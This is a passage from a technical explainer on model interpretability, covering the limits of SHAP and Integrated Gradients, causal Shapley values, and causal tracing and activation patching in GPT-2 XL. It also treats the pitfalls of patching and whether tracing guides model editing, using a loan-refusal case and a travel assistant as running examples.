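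Their main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness, also called efficiency, means that the attributions add up to the whole gap. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP with independent filling meets both conditions. Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients between a reference input and the real one, also meets them when the model is smooth enough. LIME does not meet both conditions. The researchers expect a similar result for SHAP with the conditional expectation but leave the proof to future work.

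The theorem concerns an investigator who sees only the attributions and has to choose between two descriptions of the model near one applicant, such as "the risk rises with debt" and "the risk falls with debt". Specificity is the probability that the investigator keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of switching to the second when that one is true. Both refer to the model on which the investigator does worst. The theorem states that

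$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

An investigator who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of one half, which already reaches this limit.

Two assumptions support the result:

- The feature can vary on either side of the applicant's value, and some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and to follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

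When a model has only one feature, completeness makes that feature's SHAP value equal to the model's output minus its background average. Suppose two models that use only debt both give the applicant a risk of 0.31 and average 0.20 over the background, but near her current debt, risk rises with debt in one and falls in the other. Debt gets +0.11 in both, so its SHAP value doesn't show whether slightly more debt would raise or lower her risk. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, the family contains a model with both. Tree ensembles don't strictly satisfy the second assumption, because their output moves in steps, but both models in this example could be tree ensembles.

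The result is a worst case. SHAP may be right about the bank's model, but we can't rule out that it is wrong from the SHAP values without knowing more about the model. To see how real models compare with this worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each chosen feature, they asked whether raising it would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They got the true answers by moving the feature up and down by as much as 10 per cent of its range and rerunning the network.

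SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The experiment used a version of LIME that drew its altered copies very close to the input. The `lime` package's default neighbourhood for tabular data is much wider, so a team using the default shouldn't expect the same performance.

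The theorems leave several things possible. If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour. For a very small change to a feature of a smooth model, the gradient gives the right answer, although it is useless for trees, whose output is flat between one threshold and the next. An investigator can also test the question directly by rerunning the model. For a model whose output changes by at most *L* per unit of a feature, Bilodeau and colleagues give a test with perfect specificity and

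$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

where ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, δ is the range of the feature under test and *n* is the number of runs. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 0.92 for one feature. The cost climbs steeply if several features may have to move together: the researchers estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten.

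A disputed loan seldom needs that many runs. The refused woman had four recent credit applications. The bank can find out whether fewer would have changed the model's decision by rerunning it four times, with three, two, one and no applications, while keeping the rest of her file the same. For a continuous feature such as debt, a tree ensemble has no finite *L* because its output jumps, but the team can read every debt threshold from the trees and test one value in each interval they create. This covers every output the model can produce when only her debt changes. The team has to recompute any column derived from debt at each step, or it will again test combinations of values that no real applicant could have.

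SHAP is still useful for deciding which features to test first. But for a specific question, such as "would she have been approved with two applications?", rerunning the model with that change takes less computation than SHAP and is more reliable.

### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Rerunning the model shows how its output depends on its inputs, but it can't show what would happen to a person whose circumstances changed, however accurate the attribution is. In Chen and colleagues' linear mortality model, for example, higher systolic blood pressure *lowers* the predicted risk of death. SHAP with independent filling shows this correctly, but that is no reason to conclude that raising a patient's blood pressure would prolong her life.

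In a loan dispute, a stable attribution can mislead in two ways. First, changing one real circumstance can change several of the model's inputs. If the applicant works more hours, for example, her pay will rise too. Second, a change may lower her predicted risk without changing her true risk of default, as closing an old account might.

Heskes and colleagues address the knock-on changes among inputs in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). Like Janzing and colleagues, they use the *do* notation in their value function, but they apply it to the real features rather than to the numbers inside the software, so setting a feature also changes whatever it causes. Kumar and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, which keeps the conditional expectation but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

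The two-copies example shows what these proposals do. The model again uses only one column, this time pay. In one table, the other column is hours worked, which determine pay exactly. In another, it is tax, which pay determines exactly. All the numbers are the same as before.

| Value function | Pay and hours worked | Pay and tax |
|---|---|---|
| Independent filling | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional expectation | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
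| Causal Shapley values | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Only the two causal methods distinguish hours worked from tax paid. They assign credit to hours because working more would raise pay, but none to tax because paying more tax would not. Their attributions are closer to what an applicant means when she asks what in her life led to the refusal.

The difference comes entirely from the causal direction the analyst supplied. The analyst cannot confirm that direction from the model or its predictions, and a bank with dozens of correlated columns will rarely know it for all of them. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation of asymmetric values, and it also applies to causal Shapley values. The two methods also give hours different attributions, even when the direction is right. I would not put either in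 a letter to an applicant unless the team could defend every causal claim behind it.

### How people read the plots

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a published study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a feature's effects can cancel out in the average.

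Data scientists make similar mistakes with their own models. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists using interpretability tools, including the `shap` package. Many participants did not understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet they used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Kumar and colleagues also discuss Passi and Jackson's fieldwork at a company where managers declared a model useful because its list of important features matched their business intuitions. When some features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use complicated mathematics and don't approach data as people do, so no list of features could have counted against the model.

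The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. For each case, participants saw a model's score, sometimes with a bar chart of Shapley values, and decided whether the case was a risk. The charts had the same design and differed only in which of eight value functions was used to compute the Shapley values.

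No version of the explanation reliably improved the accuracy of participants' decisions, but three clearly raised their confidence. With the conditional version, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times those without an explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were 0.99 times. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss, but they show no sign of an improvement that would justify the extra confidence.

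The version that participants found clearest fills in each absent feature separately, which breaks all the correlations between them and produces many unrealistic inputs. Clarity is therefore a poor guide for choosing a value function. Common automatic measures of explanation quality didn't predict clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that short explanations are easier to use.

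These participants were judging cases, whereas an incident team is looking for a fault in the model, so the figures may not carry over exactly. The risk still applies, because an analyst who feels surer after seeing a chart may stop before rerunning the model. Charts are even less trustworthy when the developer has something to hide, since a developer can build a model that makes harmful decisions but has harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

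## How does causal tracing find the internal states behind a decision?

Causal tracing runs a network on two inputs, copies an internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. An example with a very small network shows what this method reveals beyond SHAP values.

### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

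$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad h_2=x_1,\qquad y=2h_1+h_2$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. If each input is either 0 or 1, $h_1$ is above zero only when both inputs are 1. On the original input (1, 1), both units equal 1 and the output is 3. On the comparison input (0, 0), both units and the output are 0. An engineer who wants to explain the difference of 3 can start from the comparison and change one thing at a time:

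| Change to the run on (0, 0) | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Set $x_1$ to 1 | 1 |
| Set $x_2$ to 1 | 0 |
| Set both inputs to 1 | 3 |
| Restore $h_1$ to its original value, 1 | 2 |
| Restore $h_2$ to its original value, 1 | 1 |

SHAP compares the model's outputs on different inputs, here with (0, 0) as the only background row. Changing $x_1$ from 0 to its actual value adds 1 to the output if $x_1$ is changed first and 3 if it is changed last, so its SHAP value is the average, 2. Changing $x_2$ adds 0 or 2, so its value is 1. Causal tracing compares the outputs after restoring different internal units. Restoring $h_1$ alone recovers 2 of the original output of 3, and restoring $h_2$ alone recovers 1.

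Both methods happen to give a 2 and a 1, but an engineer would use the two results differently. If the fault may lie in the data, the engineer would check $x_1$ first because it has the larger SHAP value. The trace shows that most of the output passes through $h_1$, the unit that responds to the combination of inputs. If the network should not react to that combination, the engineer can set $h_1$ to zero, which lowers the output from 3 to 1 and keeps the separate effect of $x_1$.

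An input-based method can also detect that the inputs act in combination. The interaction between them is the output for both, minus the output for each alone, plus the output for neither: 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. This means that 2 of the 3 units of output need both inputs, but it doesn't identify which hidden unit computes them. If another network replaces $h_1$ with two identical copies, each with a weight of 1 in the output, every SHAP value and interaction score stays the same, but restoring one copy now recovers only 1 unit of output.

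### Three runs on one prompt

Meng and colleagues did the same thing with a language model and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They used three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt, and the software saves the hidden state at every token and layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The software adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. The noise hides which landmark the prompt mentions, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
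3. **Restored run.** The model starts from the noisy embeddings again, but at one token and one layer the software replaces the hidden state with the one it saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

Two differences summarise the result. If *o* is the output to explain, here "Seattle", then

$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb{P}[o]-\mathbb{P}_*[o],\qquad \mathrm{IE}\bigl(h_i^{l}\bigr)=\mathbb{P}_{*,\,\text{clean }h_i^{l}}[o]-\mathbb{P}_*[o]$$

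The asterisk marks runs with a corrupted subject, and $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*. The total effect (TE) is how much the corruption lowers the answer's probability. The indirect effect (IE) is how much restoring one clean state then raises it. For example, if the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.60 to 0.05 and restoring one state raises it to 0.35, the total effect is 0.55 and that state's indirect effect is 0.30.

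Replacing a single hidden state in this way is called activation patching. Causal tracing repeats the replacement for every token and layer and maps the indirect effect of each state. A 10-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 480 hidden states, so restoring each one separately takes 480 runs. Attribution patching can estimate many of these effects at once from gradients.

Causal tracing also works on incorrect outputs. To investigate the travel assistant's mistake, the team would trace the probability of "Portland" and look for the states that restore that wrong answer.

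### The origin in causal mediation analysis

The terms "total effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through something in between. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper he first presented in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To isolate the effect that passes through aspirin, Pearl imagines withholding the drug but giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it:

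$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y_{x^*}\bigr]$$

*Y* is recovery, *x* is treatment, *x*\* is no treatment, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin a patient would take under treatment. Meng and colleagues' indirect effect has the same form, with the corrupted prompt in place of no treatment, the clean prompt in place of treatment, and the hidden state in place of aspirin.

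This quantity is hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. The problem doesn't arise with a neural network, because an engineer can run it on both inputs, save every intermediate number and run it again.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but gave the neuron the value it had for "man", then measured the ratio again.

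They also tested attention heads, using sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, though many of the others reduced the effect when changed. According to Mueller and colleagues, this work popularised causal methods among interpretability researchers.

### What the traces of GPT-2 XL found

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers, completed correctly. In the clean runs, the correct token had an average probability of 27.0 per cent. Corrupting each prompt with ten samples of noise lowered the average to 8.47 per cent. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

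Restoring states near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt had a large effect. That was no surprise, because the model computes its answer from the final state there. The new finding was a second group of influential states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the single state at layer 15, counting from zero, recovered 8.7 points on average. (An appendix implies about 6.5 points for what appears to be the same state, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

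The researchers then tested the feed-forward blocks and attention heads separately. Restoring one layer's feed-forward or attention output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention heads in later layers copy the result to the end of the prompt.

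The figure of 6.6 points measures the effect of restoring several layers together. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored groups of neighbouring feed-forward layers in the same model. The peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the layers one by one, so a tenth of the 6.6 points can't be attributed to any single layer.

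Unlike SHAP values, indirect effects can overlap and don't have to add up to the total. The state at layer 16 contains much of the same information as the state at layer 15 and has its own large indirect effect. The 8.7 points therefore don't mean that the state at layer 15 carries 47 per cent of the answer.

The averages are also a weak guide to any one decision. When Meng and colleagues picked the most influential state at the last subject token separately for each fact and restored it, the correct token's probability rose to 19.5 per cent, a gain of 11 percentage points. The best layer evidently varies from fact to fact. Sometimes the decisive token isn't the last one in the subject, as in a sentence about who made Windows Media Player, where it was "Windows".

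Some of these individual traces would interest an incident team more than the averages. When the model named the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", which suggests it relied on a French title rather than on anything about her. In another case, no part of a musician's name had a decisive effect, and the model seemed to predict "piano" from the word "performing". SHAP scores for the words would probably have raised the same suspicions, but the trace also shows the layers at which those words had their effect.

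The researchers also applied Integrated Gradients to the hidden states for several prompts. The maps were scattered and showed neither the importance of the last subject token nor the role of the middle feed-forward blocks. The researchers concluded that causal tracing was more informative. But they judged the maps by eye and by whether the maps showed the pattern that tracing had found, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is more faithful. A better argument for tracing is that it measures an indirect effect by changing a state and recording how the output changes.

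### Replacing noise with a second prompt

Noise creates embeddings that never occurred in training, much as SHAP can create impossible applicants. Zhang and Nanda recommend changing the prompt instead, for example by replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in" for the corrupted run. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each state in one run has a counterpart in the other.

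One study compared noise with matched prompts on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. The effect of the feed-forward blocks peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with matched prompts. Across the layer-group sizes tested, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. However, matched prompts gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, so these results do not prove that noise always exaggerates the effect.

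A different task gave more direct evidence that noise disturbs a model's normal processing. After "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary". Certain attention heads at the end of the prompt copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, an average of 58 per cent of their attention went to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads' attention was split almost evenly between the two names, at 26 and 21 per cent. With a matched prompt instead of noise, their attention still focused clearly on one name, but it was the other name.

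Restoring a group of earlier heads that steer these copying heads recovered all of the original preference with matched prompts, but only about half with noise. The noise had apparently damaged more than the information about who gave the book, and restoring the earlier heads could not repair the rest.

Matched prompts also let an investigator decide what to trace. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how different pairs of prompts isolate different parts of the same task:

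| Original prompt | Second prompt | What the trace locates |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | States that identify the landmark and recall its location |
| "The Colosseum is in" | The same words in Italian | States that represent the language |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | States that select which fact to recall |

A trace finds only what differs between the two prompts. Suppose the travel company's team compares "Where is the Space Needle?" with "Where is the Liberty Bell?", to which the assistant answers "Philadelphia". The trace can find states that lead to different cities for the two landmarks. It will miss components that make the assistant name a city at all, because they have the same effect in both runs. To learn why the assistant named a city instead of saying it didn't know, the team needs a second prompt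 to which the assistant says it doesn't know, perhaps one about an invented landmark.

### Restoring a state and removing it

An investigator can also put a state from the corrupted run into the clean run and check whether the model still produces the original output. Researchers often call this "noising" and restoring a clean state "denoising", even when the corruption involves no noise. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the output, while noising tests whether it is necessary.

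The two tests can give opposite answers. Suppose states A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run:

| What the output requires | Restore A alone | Remove A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Output does not return | Output disappears |
| Either A or B | Output returns | Output remains |

If the output requires two internal states together, an investigator who restores only one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing them one at a time leads to the same mistake when either state is enough to produce the output. Real models contain this kind of redundancy, including attention heads that take over when another head stops working.

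Restoring and removing a state can give different results because, under Pearl's definitions, they measure different indirect effects. Restoring measures the indirect effect of changing the corrupted input to the clean one, and removing measures that of the reverse change. These effects have the same size in a linear model but may not in a nonlinear one.

The inputs of the two-unit network show how restoring and removing features relate to SHAP. Restoring $x_1$ alone raises the output by 1, but removing it from the original input lowers the output by 3. For $x_2$, the figures are 0 and 2. The averages, 2 and 1, are the SHAP values. This is always true with two features and one background row, because SHAP then averages the effect of adding a feature first, which is the same as restoring it alone, and the effect of adding it last, which is the reverse of removing it. The average doesn't show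 that $x_2$ has no effect alone but adds 2 when $x_1$ is present.

Restoring a late state is also hard to interpret because that state already contains the results of earlier clean processing. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, even though the model normally needs the head to produce it. Removing components one at a time identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Similarly, the result for layer 15 of GPT-2 XL shows that useful information had reached that state, but not that layer 15 supplied it.

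A team that has no suitable second prompt can replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The average is somewhat safer, because zeros may be far from anything the component normally produces. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, supports restoring, removing and replacing with zeros. It uses removal by default and suggests zeros only when no contrasting pair is available.

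### Choosing how to measure the output

Meng and colleagues measured indirect effects as changes in probability. A language model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token. As with log-odds, the same change in a logit can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A component can therefore make the same contribution to a logit in two runs but have very different indirect effects.

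They generally prefer the logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Zhang and Nanda divide the recovered part of that difference by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{normalised effect}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{restored}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit of "Portland" minus the logit of "Philadelphia" is 4 for the Space Needle question and −6 for the Liberty Bell question. If restoring one state in the Liberty Bell run raises the difference to 1, the normalised effect is (1 + 6)/(4 + 6) = 0.7.

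The choice of measure can change which internal states appear important in a causal trace. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers in their matched-prompt experiment on GPT-2 XL. The total for the last subject token was 4.33 times the total for the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Part of the last subject token's prominence in the original experiment may therefore come from the use of probability.

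Measuring probability can also miss states that oppose the answer. If the corrupted run gives an answer a probability of 0.03, restoring a state that opposes it can lower that probability by at most 0.03. On the task with John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed one such attention head when they used probability with matched prompts, but found it with the logit difference. In the travel assistant, a state that opposes "Portland" could be carrying the correct fact about Seattle, so the team would want to find it.

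The logit difference can also mislead. The corrupted run usually favours the second prompt's answer, so a replacement that merely damages the model may lower that answer's logit, which looks like a recovery of the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately.

The team must also choose which answers to compare. "Portland" minus "Philadelphia" shows what made the assistant treat the Space Needle differently from the Liberty Bell. To address the customer's complaint, the team needs "Portland" minus "Seattle", the same comparison used for the SHAP values for words. The team can calculate both measures from the same runs. If the difference for one pair is almost the same in the clean and corrupted runs, the team should not normalise that measure, because the denominator is close to zero.

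### Following a single path

When an investigator restores a state, the change can reach the output through every later component. Suppose the travel assistant's search component retrieved a page about Portland and placed it before the customer's question. Attention heads at the end of the prompt may have copied "Portland" straight from the page, or the page may have altered the state at "Needle" and later heads may have read the wrong city from there. Restoring the states at the page's tokens could bring back "Portland" in either case. Path patching restricts the change to a chosen route, so the investigator can test each possibility separately.

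*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, a 2023 paper, presents path patching as a general way to state claims about where a behaviour arises in a network. The appendix to *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a version that tests whether one attention head, the sender, affects a later component, the receiver, without going through other heads:

1. The software runs the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and saves the activations.
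2. It runs the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second prompt. It holds every other attention head at its original value and records what the receiver would now compute.
3. It runs the original prompt once more, replaces only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and measures the change in the logit difference.

The software holds the other attention heads fixed while it records the receiver's activation, so the sender cannot influence the receiver through them. A "direct" path in this procedure can still pass through feed-forward blocks, because the software recomputes those.

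Meng and colleagues used Pearl's idea of effects along selected paths to test their account of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They restored a clean state at a subject token but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern. The early states evidently depended on later feed-forward blocks to influence the answer. This is better evidence for the role of those blocks than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6 points, because it tests the path through which the states affect the answer and not just the size of each component's effect.

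Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with whole hidden states, then testing smaller components, and leaving path patching until last. The travel company may not need these steps. If the team deletes the retrieved page, reruns the assistant and gets "Seattle", it has found the source of the error without examining the model's internal states. If the answer is still "Portland", the page was not necessary for the error, and tracing can help find where in the model the wrong city comes from.

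## How can a causal trace mislead?

A causal trace measures how much a model's output changes when software replaces an internal state. It can mislead if the replacement disturbs the rest of the network, or if an investigator draws a conclusion that the measurement can't support. Attribution patching adds another source of error because it only estimates the results of these experiments.

### The map depends on the corruption and the measure

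Noise and matched prompts gave different maps of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda also compared the two methods on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had identified the attention heads that do this task, so Zhang and Nanda could check their results against a known list. They corrupted the second "John", restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

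Corruption with noise and corruption with matched prompts identified different sets of attention heads on every measure used. Neither detected more than one of the three heads that copy the right name when the measure was probability or logit difference.

The choice of words to corrupt also mattered. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every technique found all three copying heads. This changes the names the heads have to copy, whereas changing the second "John" to "Mary" keeps the same two names and alters only which one repeats. The travel company can likewise change either the landmark in the customer's question or the city on the retrieved page, and a component missing from one map may be central to the other.

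The choice of measure also matters. The logit difference ignores a head that raises the logits of all names equally, since that doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Probability missed one of the two heads that push the model away from the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the names with three unrelated ones, probability missed both heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

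A team can check for this by repeating the trace with another matched prompt and with both measures. If the maps differ, the team should work out what each pair of prompts changed and keep the trace that matches the complaint, rather than average the maps, which would hide why they differ.

### Another component fills in

Removing a component can have little effect because another component compensates for the loss. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference between "Portland" and "Seattle", and head B adds nothing when A is intact but adds 2 when A's output is missing. Removing A then lowers the difference by only 1.

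| Change to the original run | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Remove A | 2 |
| Remove B | 3 |
| Remove both | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original output | 0 |

An investigator who removes one head at a time would conclude that A matters a little and B not at all. Holding B at its original output shows that A produced the whole preference for "Portland" in the disputed run. The smaller effect measured by removing A alone is still useful because it shows that disabling A would not correct the answer. A report should therefore specify whether it describes what produced the output or what would have happened without one component.

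Removing heads in pairs exposes this kind of backup, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs. A team can realistically test pairs only among the components that already look important, plus any later heads whose output changes when the team removes one of those components.

Restoring several neighbouring layers together also detects components that work jointly, but it can make an effect look more concentrated than it is. Zhang and Nanda suggest this may happen because the group performs a step that no single layer performs alone, or because restoring the group blocks corrupted information that would otherwise enter between its layers. They advise starting with single layers and moving to groups only if the single-layer effects are small.

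### States that no real input produces

SHAP and LIME can run a model on inputs describing people who could not exist, and patching can create similarly unrealistic states inside the network. For example, one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small detects when a name has appeared twice, which helps the model answer correctly. But when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt with noise and measured probability, the head appeared to harm the answer. The noise had largely destroyed the head's normal attention pattern, so restoring its output no longer showed what it does on ordinary text.

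Matched prompts avoid unnatural inputs, but they can still create unnatural combinations of states. Suppose two internal states, *a* and *b*, are equal on every real input, and the output is

$$y=a+5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

Both states are 1 in the clean run, which outputs 1, and 0 in the corrupted run, which outputs 0. Restoring *a* alone gives an output of 6, because *a* and *b* now differ and the second term, which is always zero on real inputs, becomes nonzero. The normalised effect is also 6, although restoring everything would give 1. Values far above 1 or below 0 are therefore worth investigating, though a component that opposes the answer can also produce them.

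The *reward-lens* library includes a more general check. It measures how far a patched state lies from the states that ordinary inputs produce, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the mean of the ordinary states and Σ is their covariance, which describes how much they vary and which parts vary together. Because *a* and *b* always move together in the example, even a small disagreement between them gives a very large distance. The check has to cover both states at once because each value is normal on its own.

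The library treats a patched state that is far from normal as probably harmless if its effect is small, and as a warning if its effect is large. But a genuine cause also has a large effect, so it makes sense to repeat the patch with a different pair of prompts that leaves the state closer to normal.

### Restoring the answer by removing the problem

Restoring a clean state can bring back the right answer by removing the difficulty that the model failed to handle. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, make this argument about language models that have to infer a rule from examples. One of their prompts gives these sums, with a question mark in place of the operator:

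- 8 ? 6 = 14
- 3 ? 5 = 8
- 7 ? 2 = 5
- 9 ? 4 = 13

Three examples use "?" for addition, and one uses it for subtraction. The model then has to work out 6 ? 3. Across four models and two tasks, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. When the wrong example turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B followed the wrong rule in 81 per cent of cases.

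Jiao and colleagues found that the models represented both rules in their early and middle layers, but favoured one as the answer only in the late layers. They wanted to find the late heads that selected the wrong rule. Suppose they had copied clean states into the run with the wrong example. Restoring an early head that attends to the examples would remove the wrong rule before it reached the late heads, and the model would give the right answer. The early head would get a high score even though it doesn't select between the rules.

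Jiao and colleagues call such results systematic false positives. They don't measure how often these occur, but their argument applies to any fault with something upstream of it. Although the trace would correctly show that the early head affects the answer, it would be a mistake to conclude that the choice went wrong there.

They instead measured each head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct rule, and looked for the heads whose support fell most when the wrong example appeared. They then switched off the heads they had found. Switching off five late heads improved Qwen3-0.6B's performance by 10.3 per cent, while switching off random heads made every model worse. The gains were uneven, and never reached 2 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Switching off early heads also helped, by up to 11.1 per cent in one model, so this test alone does not distinguish the heads that take in a conflict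 from those that resolve it.

The travel assistant could have a similar fault. Suppose its search component retrieved one page that places the Space Needle in Portland and another that places it in Seattle. If the team's second prompt leaves out the Portland page, restoring almost any state that carries that page's content will change the answer. The trace can show where the assistant chose between the cities only if both prompts contain the conflict. The team could try the same two pages in the opposite order, since Jiao and colleagues found that a wrong example did more damage in some positions than in others. The pages need to have the same number of tokens. If the assistant then answers "Seattle", the trace compares a conflict the assistant resolved badly with one it resolved well.

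### Where a fact appears and where to edit it

A team that has traced a wrong answer to one layer may want to correct the model there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a trace is a good guide to where to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly, and traced each one through the model's feed-forward layers. They then used ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing, to replace each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer. In one case, they tried to make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

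They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{false})-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}{1-p_{\text{before}}(\text{false})}$$

A causal trace can be a poor guide to which layer to edit, because edits at a layer generally work no better for the facts that tracing located there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score, which measures an edit's success, was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8 per cent.

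These figures alone slightly overstate the case against tracing. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for a trace to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where the choice of layer explained much less of the result. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained. It did best when the edit had to make the model give the right answer from a noisy prompt. That task is close to what a causal trace does and has little practical use.

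The result shows that the layer with the largest tracing effect isn't necessarily the best one to edit. A successful edit also doesn't confirm a trace, since edits succeeded at layers where tracing had found little effect.

The result does not refute the trace, because a trace identifies states that carry information while the model processes one prompt, whereas an edit changes weights. Each layer adds to a running total, so one layer can override a fact that another layer supplied. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Portland", and layer 12 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 12 subtract 9 whenever the text mentions the Space Needle would reverse the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation like this but leave testing it to later work. They also note that ROME works better on average when it targets the last token of the subject's name, the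 position that causal tracing identified.

Their experiments used short English prompts and models of up to six billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. It would be safest for the travel company to try an edit at several layers and measure its effects. Hase and colleagues' other two scores measure whether the edit carries over to paraphrases and whether it leaves similar subjects unchanged. For example, an edit that makes the model place the Space Needle in Seattle should not make it place Portland's landmarks there.

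### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often use attribution patching to estimate the effects. Let *a* be an activation, *a* + δ its replacement, and *M* the output measure as a function of that activation, with the rest of the input fixed. Exact patching measures

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a)$$

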